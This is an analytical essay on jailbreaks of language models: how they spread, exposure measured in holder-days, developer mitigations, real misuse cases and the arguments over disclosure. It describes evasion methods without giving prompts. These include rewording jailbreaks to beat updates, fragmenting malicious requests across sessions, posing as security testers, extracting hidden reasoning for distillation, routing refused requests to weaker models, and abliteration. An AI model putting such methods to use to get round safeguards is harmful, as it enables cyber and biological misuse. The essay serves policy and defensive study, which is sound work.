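| Ease of retrieval | Minutes a person needs to find a working copy by search, without knowing its name | About fifteen minutes for some of FAR.AI's material |
| Inclusion in tools | Date when a scanner or attack program first includes it | 0DIN's catalog of known jailbreaks |
| Provider traffic | Number of separate accounts using it each week | 54 jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues found among about 19,700 chatbot prompts |

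Averaging the six indicators into one score would understate leaks, as it does in OWASP's method. A jailbreak that anyone can find with a two-minute search is fully available even if it is on only one website, so ease of retrieval should set the score for a public technique. The other indicators help an analyst predict whether a technique that is still hard to find will stay that way, and whether removing one copy would achieve anything.

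All six can miss private groups. Researchers can study only the groups they find and enter, so a technique may be months older than its earliest known copy. Monitoring systems miss more when they concentrate on sources that have been productive before. Gasmi and colleagues' system favors such sources, and on Reddit it favors threads with a lot of discussion. This saves effort, but makes the system more likely to miss jailbreaks posted in quiet or unfamiliar places.

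People also reword techniques when they copy them. Shen and colleagues' method compares text, so it can treat a thoroughly rewritten or translated version of a technique as new. It can also group two different techniques together because they open with the same borrowed paragraphs. Searching by meaning can pick up harmless prompts for games and stories, since many jailbreaks closely resemble them.

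Rewording also helps attackers get around model updates. In November 2023, an update to GPT-3.5 cut the success rate of the large groups' most effective jailbreak from nearly 100% to 48%, but slightly altered versions then succeeded up to 86% of the time. A developer who searched only for the original text might have concluded that the technique was dying out.

Popularity is weak evidence that a jailbreak works. Before that update, jailbreaks from the large groups succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 64% for a sample from the small groups. Sixteen of the 129 jailbreaks in the sample worked more than 95% of the time, even though few people had shared them. These rates also overstate how well the jailbreaks work, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the test questions without one. Some of the questions asked for legal or financial advice, which the model often gave without a jailbreak.

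Labels are another source of error. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 prompts labeled as jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' published data and found that only about a third were universal. Many of the others were role-playing scenarios written to get explicit stories, which nobody could reuse for a different request. An analyst who counted every post labeled "jailbreak" would greatly overestimate the number of reusable techniques in circulation.

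Provider traffic is the closest of the six to actual use, but outsiders generally can't see it because of privacy rules. Piet and colleagues found their 54 examples in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They examined only the prompts that had led a test model to produce harmful text, so they may have missed others. Providers should count accounts rather than messages, because one enthusiast can send thousands of messages. Providers also can't easily tell an attacker from a curious user or a researcher.

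A developer can still detect spread in its traffic that no public search would find. If several unrelated accounts start using the same technique in nearly identical words, and no public copy exists, they probably got it from a private source, but if the wording differs, they may have found it independently. The developer could try to find and infiltrate a private group, but secrecy does little to stop others from discovering a technique independently.

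## How long a model stays exposed

A developer that spots a technique in its traffic can start work on a mitigation, but anyone who knows the technique can keep using it until the mitigation works. The amount of misuse a technique makes possible therefore depends on how many people know it and how long it keeps working.

### The life of a technique

Someone finds a jailbreak technique and uses it alone or with a few others. One of them may report it to the developer, post it publicly, or do both. Once it is public, programmers can build it into tools. The developer introduces a mitigation, and use declines as the technique stops working or people switch to a better one. The order varies, and a developer may block a technique before anyone reports it.

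| Stage | Who can date it |
|---|---|
| First discovery | The finder, and usually nobody else |
| Private use | The developer, if it keeps the conversations and recognizes the technique |
| Report | The finder and the developer |
| Publication | Anyone, as long as a dated copy survives |
| Inclusion in tools | Anyone, if the tool is public |
| Mitigation | The developer; outsiders can only notice that the technique has stopped working |
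| Decline | The developer, from its traffic |

Outsiders can date a jailbreak technique's publication fairly well, but they usually have to guess when it was found and when a fix was ready. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) puts 19 days between Amazon's report and Fable 5's return, but these dates don't establish when the engineers found the technique or when the new classifier was ready. Negotiations with the government took up much of that time, so the technical work may have been quicker.

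Developers, too, can miss the first use of a technique when they search their logs, because some conversations are never stored. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform hid their requests by using a service with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep the conversations.

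### Counting holder-days

One way to measure total exposure is to take the number of people who have the technique each day, multiply it by the share of attempts that still succeed, and add up the days:

E = N(1) × s(1) + N(2) × s(2) + … + N(d) × s(d)

Here N(t) is the number of holders on day t, s(t) is the share of attempts that succeed on that day, and d is the number of days counted. The result is in holder-days. Twenty holders of a technique that always works add 20 holder-days each day, and so do 40 holders of one that works half the time.

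Three invented cases show how the total can vary. In each, the technique always works until the developer fixes it.

| Case | Holders | Before the fix | After the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained secret | 5 | 14 days: 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Public post | 10, then 100, then 1,000 | 3 days: 1,110 | 1% still works for 30 days: 300 | 1,410 |
| Rediscovered secret | 105 | 60 days: 6,300 | 0 | 6,300 |

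The public post reaches 10 people on the first day, 100 by the second and 1,000 by the third, when the developer releases a fix. The fix is incomplete, so the 1,000 holders still add 10 holder-days every day for a month.

The developer can't tell the rediscovered secret from the contained one, because it knows of five holders in both cases. In the rediscovered case, 100 other people have found the technique independently. The developer thinks the matter can wait and takes 60 days to fix the vulnerability. It would estimate the exposure at 300 holder-days, but the true figure is 21 times as high.

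Which case applies depends mostly on how many people find the technique independently and how quickly the developer fixes it. If the developer fixes a secret technique in 14 days, about 96 people would have to find it independently for the total to match the public post's 1,410. If the fix takes 60 days, 19 would be enough. If the developer took a week instead of three days to fix the publicly posted technique, its total would rise to 5,410, even if nobody else saw the post after the third day.

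The calculation's main weakness is that it treats all holders alike. If the five people with the contained secret are the researcher and four of the developer's engineers, nobody willing to misuse the technique has it, and the 70 holder-days carry almost no risk. But a capable attacker can do a lot of damage in very few holder-days. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, named GTG-1002 by the company, that used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. After detecting the group, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. If the group counts as one holder, those ten days come to at most ten holder-days, far fewer than in any of the invented cases.

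Holder-days are therefore more useful for comparing different responses to the same technique than for comparing one technique with another.

### How fast developers can block a technique

The developer of a hosted model can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model, updating its classifiers or banning accounts. Retraining is the slowest of these. Piet and colleagues note that it is so expensive and time-consuming that a deployed model's refusal training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate classifier is much smaller than the model, so the developer can update it far more often.

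*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a classifier can learn from one example of an attack. The researchers started with one successful use of each of six published attack methods. A language model then wrote imitations of each example aimed at other harmful requests, in up to 1,000 attempts per method. The researchers trained the classifier on these imitations and harmless prompts.

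On average across three target models, new attacks that used the same methods succeeded 99.6% less often than before, and altered versions that the classifier had not seen succeeded 93.6% less often. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests. Across both kinds of attack, about 12% still succeeded when the researchers trained the classifier without imitations, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set.

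For the invented public post, these reductions would leave 0.4% of attempts working if people copied the technique as posted and 6.4% if they altered it. Over 30 days, 1,000 holders would add 120 holder-days of exposure in the first case and 1,920 in the second. Because 1,920 is more than the exposure before the fix, a developer that quickly blocks only the posted version may have dealt with less than half of the problem.

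The experiment is a limited guide to real attacks because Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, whereas an attacker can keep adjusting a prompt until it gets past the new classifier. They also measured how many examples a defense needs, not how many days a company takes to collect them and then test and deploy the new classifier. The Fable 5 classifier is one of the few cases with known dates, and these give only an upper limit of 19 days.

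A developer also has to notice a technique before responding to it. Peng and colleagues assume the developer can recognize harmful answers after the model has sent them. That may be good enough when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges, because the developer can interrupt them, but it helps little if a single answer is enough to cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues suggest that bug bounties could give developers earlier warning, and that monitoring works better if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to the attackers'.

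Banning the people who use a jailbreak does not affect the technique itself. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that the platform used to evade regional blocks. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Anthropic also banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic can now require identity verification for suspicious accounts. Without such a check, a ban may interrupt the model's exposure to a determined attacker for only a few days.

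Some methods are hard to block because each request looks harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware. When the user split the work into fragments across smaller sessions, Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently. A classifier that recognizes a particular prompt does little to stop a person who asks for ordinary pieces of software and assembles them elsewhere. To catch such a person, the developer has to connect requests across sessions and accounts, which takes longer than checking a single message.

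### Attackers who switch models

One developer's fix doesn't protect another developer's model. If 1,000 people have a technique that also works on a competitor's model, and the competitor learns of it ten days later, those ten days add 10,000 holder-days, about seven times the total for the public post in the table.

Techniques don't always transfer between models, but an attacker can take the request to a weaker model instead of adapting the technique. The developer of the virologists' platform automated this with a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. The developer later routed biology prompts to more permissive models from the start. A test of the new version counted it as a failure if a prompt that Claude would normally reject reached Claude.

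Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, made a similar choice by hand. According to Anthropic, its researchers tried to extract Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities to train their own model, but gave up when the safeguards degraded the results. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged that those models had weaker safeguards.

A user blocked on one model may turn to a weaker one from the same developer. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic's biological classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models. Anthropic judges that these two models gave limited help, mostly clerical. The researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 only after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. A developer can end an old model's exposure to a jailbreak technique by withdrawing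 the model, but legitimate customers lose it too.

These cases make the best-defended model look safer than the market as a whole. They also show that displacement can reduce harm, because an attacker who has to use a weaker model gets less help. To know what a mitigation achieved, a developer would have to find out where the attackers went, but it can see only its own traffic. In several cases Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies, which could then look for the same people.

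### Open-weight models

A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download and run. Nobody can recall the copies, so a technique that works on a downloaded model today will still work on that copy in ten years. A thousand people with such a technique add 365,000 holder-days a year, and no fix can stop the total from growing.

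*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, discusses terrorist misuse of open models and "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. A forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, adds that many developers of open models include few safeguards in the first place.

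An attacker can download a version of one of these models with the safeguards already removed, instead of finding a jailbreak or getting one from someone else. If removing safeguards is easy, keeping a jailbreak secret gives almost no protection. The Combating Terrorism Center points out that developers can test and improve guardrails between releases, but this helps only people who adopt the newer release, and an attacker has no reason to.

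The capability gain from an old model can still fall as other tools improve, even though the model itself works as well as it did when attackers downloaded it.

Open copies can also make a ban less effective. A China-based researcher used Claude to build targeting software for electronic warfare and connected the same software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the researcher's accounts, but it had no control over the other model.

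A jailbreak of a hosted model can have similarly lasting effects. Several Chinese AI companies used special prompts to make Claude reveal its internal reasoning, then trained their own models on the results, which is a form of distillation. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to the new models. It also says its own research found that distilled models can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges used to train them contained little about either. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors from doing this. If Anthropic is right, though, blocking the prompts prevents further collection but doesn't undo what the other models have already learned, and a company could publish those models' weights.

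### Where attackers get their techniques

The attacks by the group GTG-1002 are the best-documented case of a jailbreak used in a real operation. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

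Anthropic does not say whether the group wrote its prompts or took them from a public source. Most of the group's other tools were open-source security programs, so it clearly used public material when convenient. People were already sharing role-playing jailbreaks in 2023, so the general idea was public too. But a skilled intruder could easily think of posing as a security tester without reading about it. The case shows that a widely known type of technique worked in a serious attack, but not that publication made the attack possible.

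Anthropic's 2026 threat report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Many of the people involved, including a group in Yemen developing missile guidance software, concealed their purpose or split the work across sessions. Anthropic doesn't trace these methods to a public post. Like the security-tester story, they are methods an ordinary person might try after a refusal.

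One AI company searched for techniques itself by sending Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method of extracting the model's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but some methods worked, and the company then used them in a larger operation. This resembles FAR.AI's random search, except that the company intended to use what it found.

Two other companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, used the same method to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. One may have learned it from the other, both may have bought it or read about it, or each may have found it independently. Anthropic reports the match but doesn't explain it. An explanation would help show whether such techniques spread mainly through contact or through rediscovery.

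Attackers have clearly adopted public tools of another kind. Some of the groups in the 2026 report ran their attacks with PentAGI or similar agent frameworks, which let a model carry out a sequence of hacking tasks. These frameworks make a jailbroken or compliant model easier to weaponize, but they aren't jailbreaks themselves. Anthropic says the method it documented in November 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its own publication may have contributed, but so may better models and the public frameworks, and the report can't show how much each one mattered.

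Some misuse doesn't require a jailbreak. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange Anthropic sampled, so keeping jailbreaks secret would not have hindered the studio. Anthropic (2025) had described a romance scam bot the year before.

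Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its reports and says they aren't typical, so a petty criminal who copied a prompt from a forum would be unlikely to appear. It can also report only the misuse it found on its own models. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the 2026 cases involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period, and attackers could often get what they wanted from other models.

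### What the software record adds

Researchers have better data on how publication affects attacks on software. In a 2012 study, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of the security company Symantec used records from 11 million computers to examine 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and afterwards their volume grew by as much as 100,000 times.

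The long period before disclosure resembles the rediscovered secret, in which a few people use a flaw that defenders don't know about, and the growth in attacks afterwards resembles the public post. Neither number measures damage directly, since people with a secret exploit may save it for valuable targets, and many of the later attacks may hit computers with little on them. The study also covers disclosure of the flaw as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of publishing working exploit code.

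The comparison between software flaws and jailbreaks is closest for open-weight models, which are like machines that nobody will ever patch. The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once, so use of a public jailbreak could rise sharply and then fall steeply, whereas the rise for a software flaw would last for months.

The 2012 figures also predate AI tools that find and exploit flaws. Anthropic reports that a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and that one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Other criminals race to exploit flaws on a large scale after a patch appears. Both the period when a flaw is secret and the rush to exploit it after publication may be quite different now.

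### Which links to harm are measured

The argument that a public jailbreak causes harm has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A public post gives the technique to more people | Measured for 2023, from dated copies and the accounts that shared them |
| More people then use it on a model | Mostly assumed; the developer has the traffic |
| It keeps working despite mitigation | Measured in tests of particular models |
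| The model's answers help someone cause harm | Observed in individual cases, but not traced to a public post |

The second step is the weakest because votes and copies show interest in a jailbreak, not how much a post increases its use. The software study could measure an increase in attacks because security programs on millions of privately owned computers recorded them. The equivalent records for a hosted model belong to its developer.

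For the most serious harms, even the last step is a forecast. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) treats a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI as yet to happen, and ends with nine predictions about how the first one might occur. Nobody can yet compare attacks that followed a publication with attacks that didn't, so a claim that publishing a particular technique would make such an attack more likely rests on reasoning about what attackers could do. Developers may still be right to guard against an attack before there is data on it.

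A developer could measure the second step with records it already has. It could count the accounts that used a technique in the weeks before and after a public post, and compare them with the accounts using similar unposted techniques. Anthropic has also summarized the activity of each of the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If investigators recorded whether the prompts in each case matched one that was already public, they could estimate how often attackers rely on published techniques. The estimate would probably be too high for attackers in general, because a developer is more likely to catch someone who uses a prompt it already knows.

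## The arguments for and against publishing a technique

Researchers who find a jailbreak have to decide how much to publish without knowing how often attackers copy published techniques, and their choices vary widely. Pliny the Liberator posts his claimed jailbreaks on X, and academic teams describe theirs in papers, sometimes with code. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty agree to keep theirs secret. Governments differ too. The UK AI Security Institute published a paper in February 2026 on an attack method that, according to CNAS, made jailbreaks easier to find. Anthropic says the US government described Amazon's jailbreak to it only verbally.

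Publishing can mean announcing that a jailbreak exists, explaining the technique, posting a prompt that works, or releasing a tool that writes such prompts. Each step helps a wider group of attackers than the one before.

### An argument borrowed from software security

AI researchers had a similar dispute in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews, and called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics also used arguments from software security. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed an example to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that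 holding it back was futile.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether these borrowed arguments hold for AI. In its framework, publication helps attackers only if they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway and can use it. The same two conditions apply to defenders, but their benefit also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to put into use. The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open science, which could justify publishing research even if it makes misuse somewhat easier.

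Software flaws often meet the conditions for publication. A vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and most computers can receive it over the internet. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves.

The case for publishing is weaker in other fields. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbor protect itself.

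Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to these cases than to software. They described criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the way people recognize each other by voice, a weakness nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

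Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before chatbots were widely used, and mostly about research that gives people new abilities, whereas a jailbreak defeats a protection. A jailbreak of a hosted model is like a software flaw because the developer can change the model for everyone at once, but as with the master-key problem, the weakness often comes from how the system works. The resulting harm may be even harder to prevent. If a jailbroken model helps someone make a pathogen, blocking the technique afterwards doesn't provide a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions therefore apply to jailbreaks better than their overall conclusion does.

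### The case for publishing

The argument for publication has four premises:

1. Capable attackers will find the technique anyway.
2. Public pressure makes developers fix it faster.
3. Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims only if findings are open.
4. Other developers can protect their own models once they know the technique.

Whether capable attackers will find a technique anyway depends on the model. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for about $58 each but none for Fable 5. Even for a weak model, the premise covers only the most capable attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication does most for people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a technique but not to discover it. One way to express this is

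gain from publication = a × (1 − d)

where a is the chance that an attacker can use the technique once it is public, and d is the chance that he would have obtained it without publication. The figures below are invented.

| Attacker | Would have it anyway | Can use a description | Gain from a description | Can use a ready-made prompt | Gain from a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 95% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
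| Competent amateur | 10% | 70% | 63% | 95% | 86% |
| Beginner | 1% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 89% |

A description of a jailbreak technique mostly helps competent amateurs, while a ready-made prompt helps beginners just as much. Experts gain little from either, but this supports publication only where experts would do most of the damage, which is more plausible for espionage than for petty crime.

People who publish a technique sometimes also argue that another researcher would soon have published it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every researcher could use it. They suggest asking "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is a good rule when the field's members can agree on a policy, but it is less persuasive when some people post jailbreaks whatever the others decide, because one team's restraint then protects people only briefly.

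Research on software vulnerabilities gives some support to the claim about public pressure. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found in 2005 that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the protected period, the time a vendor has to release a patch before the flaw becomes public. An earlier version of the analysis favored neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure. Vendors left alone take too long to release patches, so a body such as CERT/CC can reduce total harm by shortening the protected period.

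Publishing working exploit code is a cruder way to pressure companies. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's analysis of 473 exploited flaws. Releasing exploits before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat the problem as urgent. But the research concerned corporate networks, where someone has to install each patch, so the result may not apply to the developer of a hosted model.

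For jailbreaks, the evidence on pressure is limited to a few cases. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote the article on disclosure with Gleave, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. A researcher in his position could reasonably conclude that only a public post would get the company's attention. He and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead of signing an agreement that silences them indefinitely. They consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before the company has fixed it, but they blame the lack of alternatives as well as the people who post.

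In June 2026, under pressure from export controls, Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks. The controls followed a private report, so the case shows that a developer can respond to pressure without publication. Google has argued that disclosure programs are the wrong answer for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support them on blocking known methods. But Google could still be right that removing the underlying weakness takes years, so public pressure is more likely to produce a quick block than a lasting repair.

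The case for outside checking is stronger. Developers grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own models, and those that have advertised their safeguards have an incentive to be lenient. When Anthropic and Pliny disagreed about Fable 5, nobody else could establish who was right. CNAS found that the severity of Amazon's jailbreak was still disputed two weeks after the export controls.

Publishing a technique does not always let others check it, though. Outsiders can test a prompt on a hosted model only while the developer still offers the version it worked on, which is also when the prompt is easiest to misuse. If a researcher publishes the full technique only after the fix, readers who try the prompt will find that it fails, and they can't tell whether it ever worked.

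Other developers would benefit from learning about a technique that works on their models, but a private message would help them as much as publication. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to share such information, although Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the Forum to disclose how much members use it. Publication is more useful to developers outside the Forum, including small companies and volunteers who release open models, because the person who finds a technique may not know about them or be able to reach them.

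### What happened when software flaws became public

Both sides cite the history of software disclosure. The most detailed evidence on how attackers respond comes from *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006). The researchers matched 328 software flaws to nine weeks of traffic, recorded between November 2002 and December 2003 on 14 honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attacks.

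They began with a model of an attacker's incentives. The expected benefit of launching k attacks is

benefit = ρ × k × n × (1 − θ)

where ρ is the value of one successful attack, n is the share of computers that have the flaw, and θ is the share that their owners have correctly patched. The attacker also has to pay for developing or acquiring an exploit. Publication tells more attackers about the flaw and makes exploits cheaper, but it also leads users to protect themselves, which reduces the benefit. The model can't determine which effect is larger, so the researchers turned to the data.

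Once the researchers accounted for how long each flaw had been public, they found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks. Patching an unpublished flaw caused a sudden rise in attacks, because the patch revealed the flaw, followed by a gradual decline. Attacks on secret flaws grew slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. On average, patched flaws attracted more attacks than either secret flaws or published flaws without a patch, but that comparison is misleading because it ignores time since publication.

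The last result favors publication, but it conflicts with the 2012 Symantec study, in which attacks grew enormously after disclosure. The two studies measured different things, since Symantec's researchers chose flaws that attackers had already exploited in secret, whereas Arora and colleagues drew theirs at random and found attacks on only 44 of the 328. Arora and colleagues also used honeypots, which miss attackers who choose their targets. They could count an attack only if it matched a known signature, so they may have missed some attacks on secret flaws.

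More recent evidence shows how quickly unselective attackers use published code. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes honeypots that the security company Trustwave ran in six countries, imitating five business products. The honeypots recorded traffic from more than 38,000 internet addresses. Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) began sending exploits within days to weeks after a proof of concept was published.

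Under Arora and colleagues' model, these results may not carry over to jailbreaks. In software, θ rises gradually as millions of owners install a patch, and publication encourages them to install it sooner. Users of a hosted AI model can't raise θ themselves, so it stays at zero until the developer acts, then jumps for everyone. Attackers also get no patch to study, so fixing a secret jailbreak should not cause the sudden rise in attacks that followed the patching of secret software flaws. Compared with software, publishing before a fix is therefore harder to justify, and fixing quietly first works better.

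### The case for restraint

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) provides the vocabulary for the argument against publishing. It defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public, because this shows an adversary with many options which ones are worth pursuing.

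A working jailbreak prompt is a data hazard, and an explanation of the technique is an idea hazard. News coverage of a jailbreak can be an attention hazard even if it includes neither the prompt nor the explanation. Leaving the prompt out of a publication therefore addresses only the data hazard.

Bostrom thinks the best response to dangerous information is often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information are so large. He also warns that clumsy suppression backfires, since an adversary may infer from it that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a dull book by his account, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. The export controls on Fable 5 may have had a similar effect by making an obscure jailbreak international news.

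The argument for restraint also has four premises:

1. Less skilled attackers depend on what others publish.
2. Fixes are partial.
3. Ordinary users can do nothing to protect themselves.
4. Some affected models can never be fixed.

Trustwave's study supports the claim that some attackers depend on publication, since the botnets it studied sent exploits soon after other people published the code. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks for troubleshooting weapons and planning attacks. This suggests that people who can't find a technique themselves can still be taught one, but it isn't evidence that the instructors learned theirs from a public post. Beginners may also gain less from a successful jailbreak, because they are less able to spot mistakes in a model's answers or carry out what the answers describe.

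The UK AI Security Institute's paper raises a different concern because it describes a method for finding jailbreaks. Publishing a good search method can make many techniques easier to rediscover, rather than revealing just one. CNAS says the method started a new era of easier discovery, but its evidence is the institute's own success against GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, which doesn't establish that attackers have adopted the method. Developers can also use the method to test their models before release, but as with the master-key attack, finding more flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them.

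Sources disagree about how far companies can fix jailbreaks. CNAS calls jailbreaks fundamental to machine learning, because a model learns where to refuse from a limited set of examples and no set covers every case. Gleave and Barton-Cooper are more optimistic and write that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. They probably mean that the company can block the reported technique, which is compatible with CNAS's view that the model remains vulnerable to others.

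When a developer can only partly fix a weakness, the case for publishing the technique is weaker because attackers can adapt it to get around the fix. But the case for secrecy is weaker too, because other people will probably keep finding the weakness, and customers and governments have a stronger claim to know about it. If they were told that the weakness exists and how much harm it allows, they could act without seeing the prompt.

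Ordinary users largely can't protect themselves, and the likely victim of a jailbreak may not use the model at all. A hospital can't retrain the chatbot that an attacker uses to break into its network, but it can improve its security. CNAS suggests that governments help likely targets do this when a jailbreak unlocks new cyberattack capabilities. Businesses that build products on a model can switch to another one. All of them need to know what the jailbroken model can do, but few need to know the technique used to jailbreak it.

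The argument that some models can never be fixed applies mostly to open-weight models. Publishing a technique that works on them has permanent effects, but these may be small because attackers can often remove the safeguards without a jailbreak. Permanence matters more when removing the safeguards is difficult or damages the model, or when the technique also works on a much more capable hosted model. In the last case, publishing a study of the open model could endanger the hosted model even if the researchers tested only the open one.

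### Why developers treat subjects differently

Anthropic considers responsible public disclosure of software flaws a net benefit because defenders gain more from the reports than attackers do. It quotes a US government statement that disclosing new flaws responsibly is usually "clearly in the national interest". Anthropic applies this argument to flaws that models find in software, but not to every way of jailbreaking the models.

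Anthropic's rules on publishing jailbreaks differ by subject. Researchers who report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 may publish them after coordinating the timing with the company, while those in the biology program need its consent even after a fix. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the cyber program followed the dispute with the US government.

Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison of fields suggests a better justification. If a jailbroken model finds flaws in software, defenders can use the same output to fix them. There may be no vaccine or treatment for a pathogen that a model helps someone create, so a mistake is much more dangerous. This justifies more caution about publishing biological jailbreaks, especially full prompts and answers, but it doesn't obviously justify never disclosing that a jailbreak existed or how long the developer took to fix it.

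Bostrom gives reasons to be suspicious of such secrecy. Policies that restrict information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that people with access to secrets gain status from it and come to see publication as a threat. Bostrom also describes a norm hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions will erode people's commitment to reporting the truth. A field that routinely accepts safety claims nobody can check would run that risk.

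### Publishing part of a finding

Most researchers have options between full publication and silence. They can delay publication, leave out the prompts, share the technique only with vetted people, or publish only statistics. Each of these makes the finding harder for outsiders to check.

| Option | What attackers still learn | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Publish after a fix | A technique that they may be able to adapt | The chance to test it on the original model |
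| Publish results without prompts | That the model can be jailbroken, and perhaps roughly how | The means to reproduce the results |
| Share with vetted researchers | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | Any check that doesn't rely on the vetted group |
| Publish aggregate statistics | Which models are weakest | The ability to examine any single case |

Delaying publication harms the public least when the fix is quick and complete. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, with up to 30 more for users to install the patch. A hosted model doesn't need the extra 30 days because users install nothing. A few independent testers could still confirm the finding after the public version had changed if the developer kept the old version running for them.

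Publishing a technique without its prompts protects against beginners more than experts. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a scientific insight is most useful to capable attackers who could almost have reached it alone, while code is most useful to less capable attackers who can't write their own. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose secrecy agreements that cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Readers would then have to trust the researcher's description, so a careless or ambitious researcher could exaggerate a minor jailbreak, and a developer could dismiss a serious one.

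Some researchers might prefer to publish a defense, such as a classifier that recognizes the technique, instead of the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers can also learn from defenses. Grover's developers built a detector for the model's fake articles and found that the articles it missed were harder to catch afterwards, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of a jailbreak classifier could likewise test prompts against it without alerting the developer.

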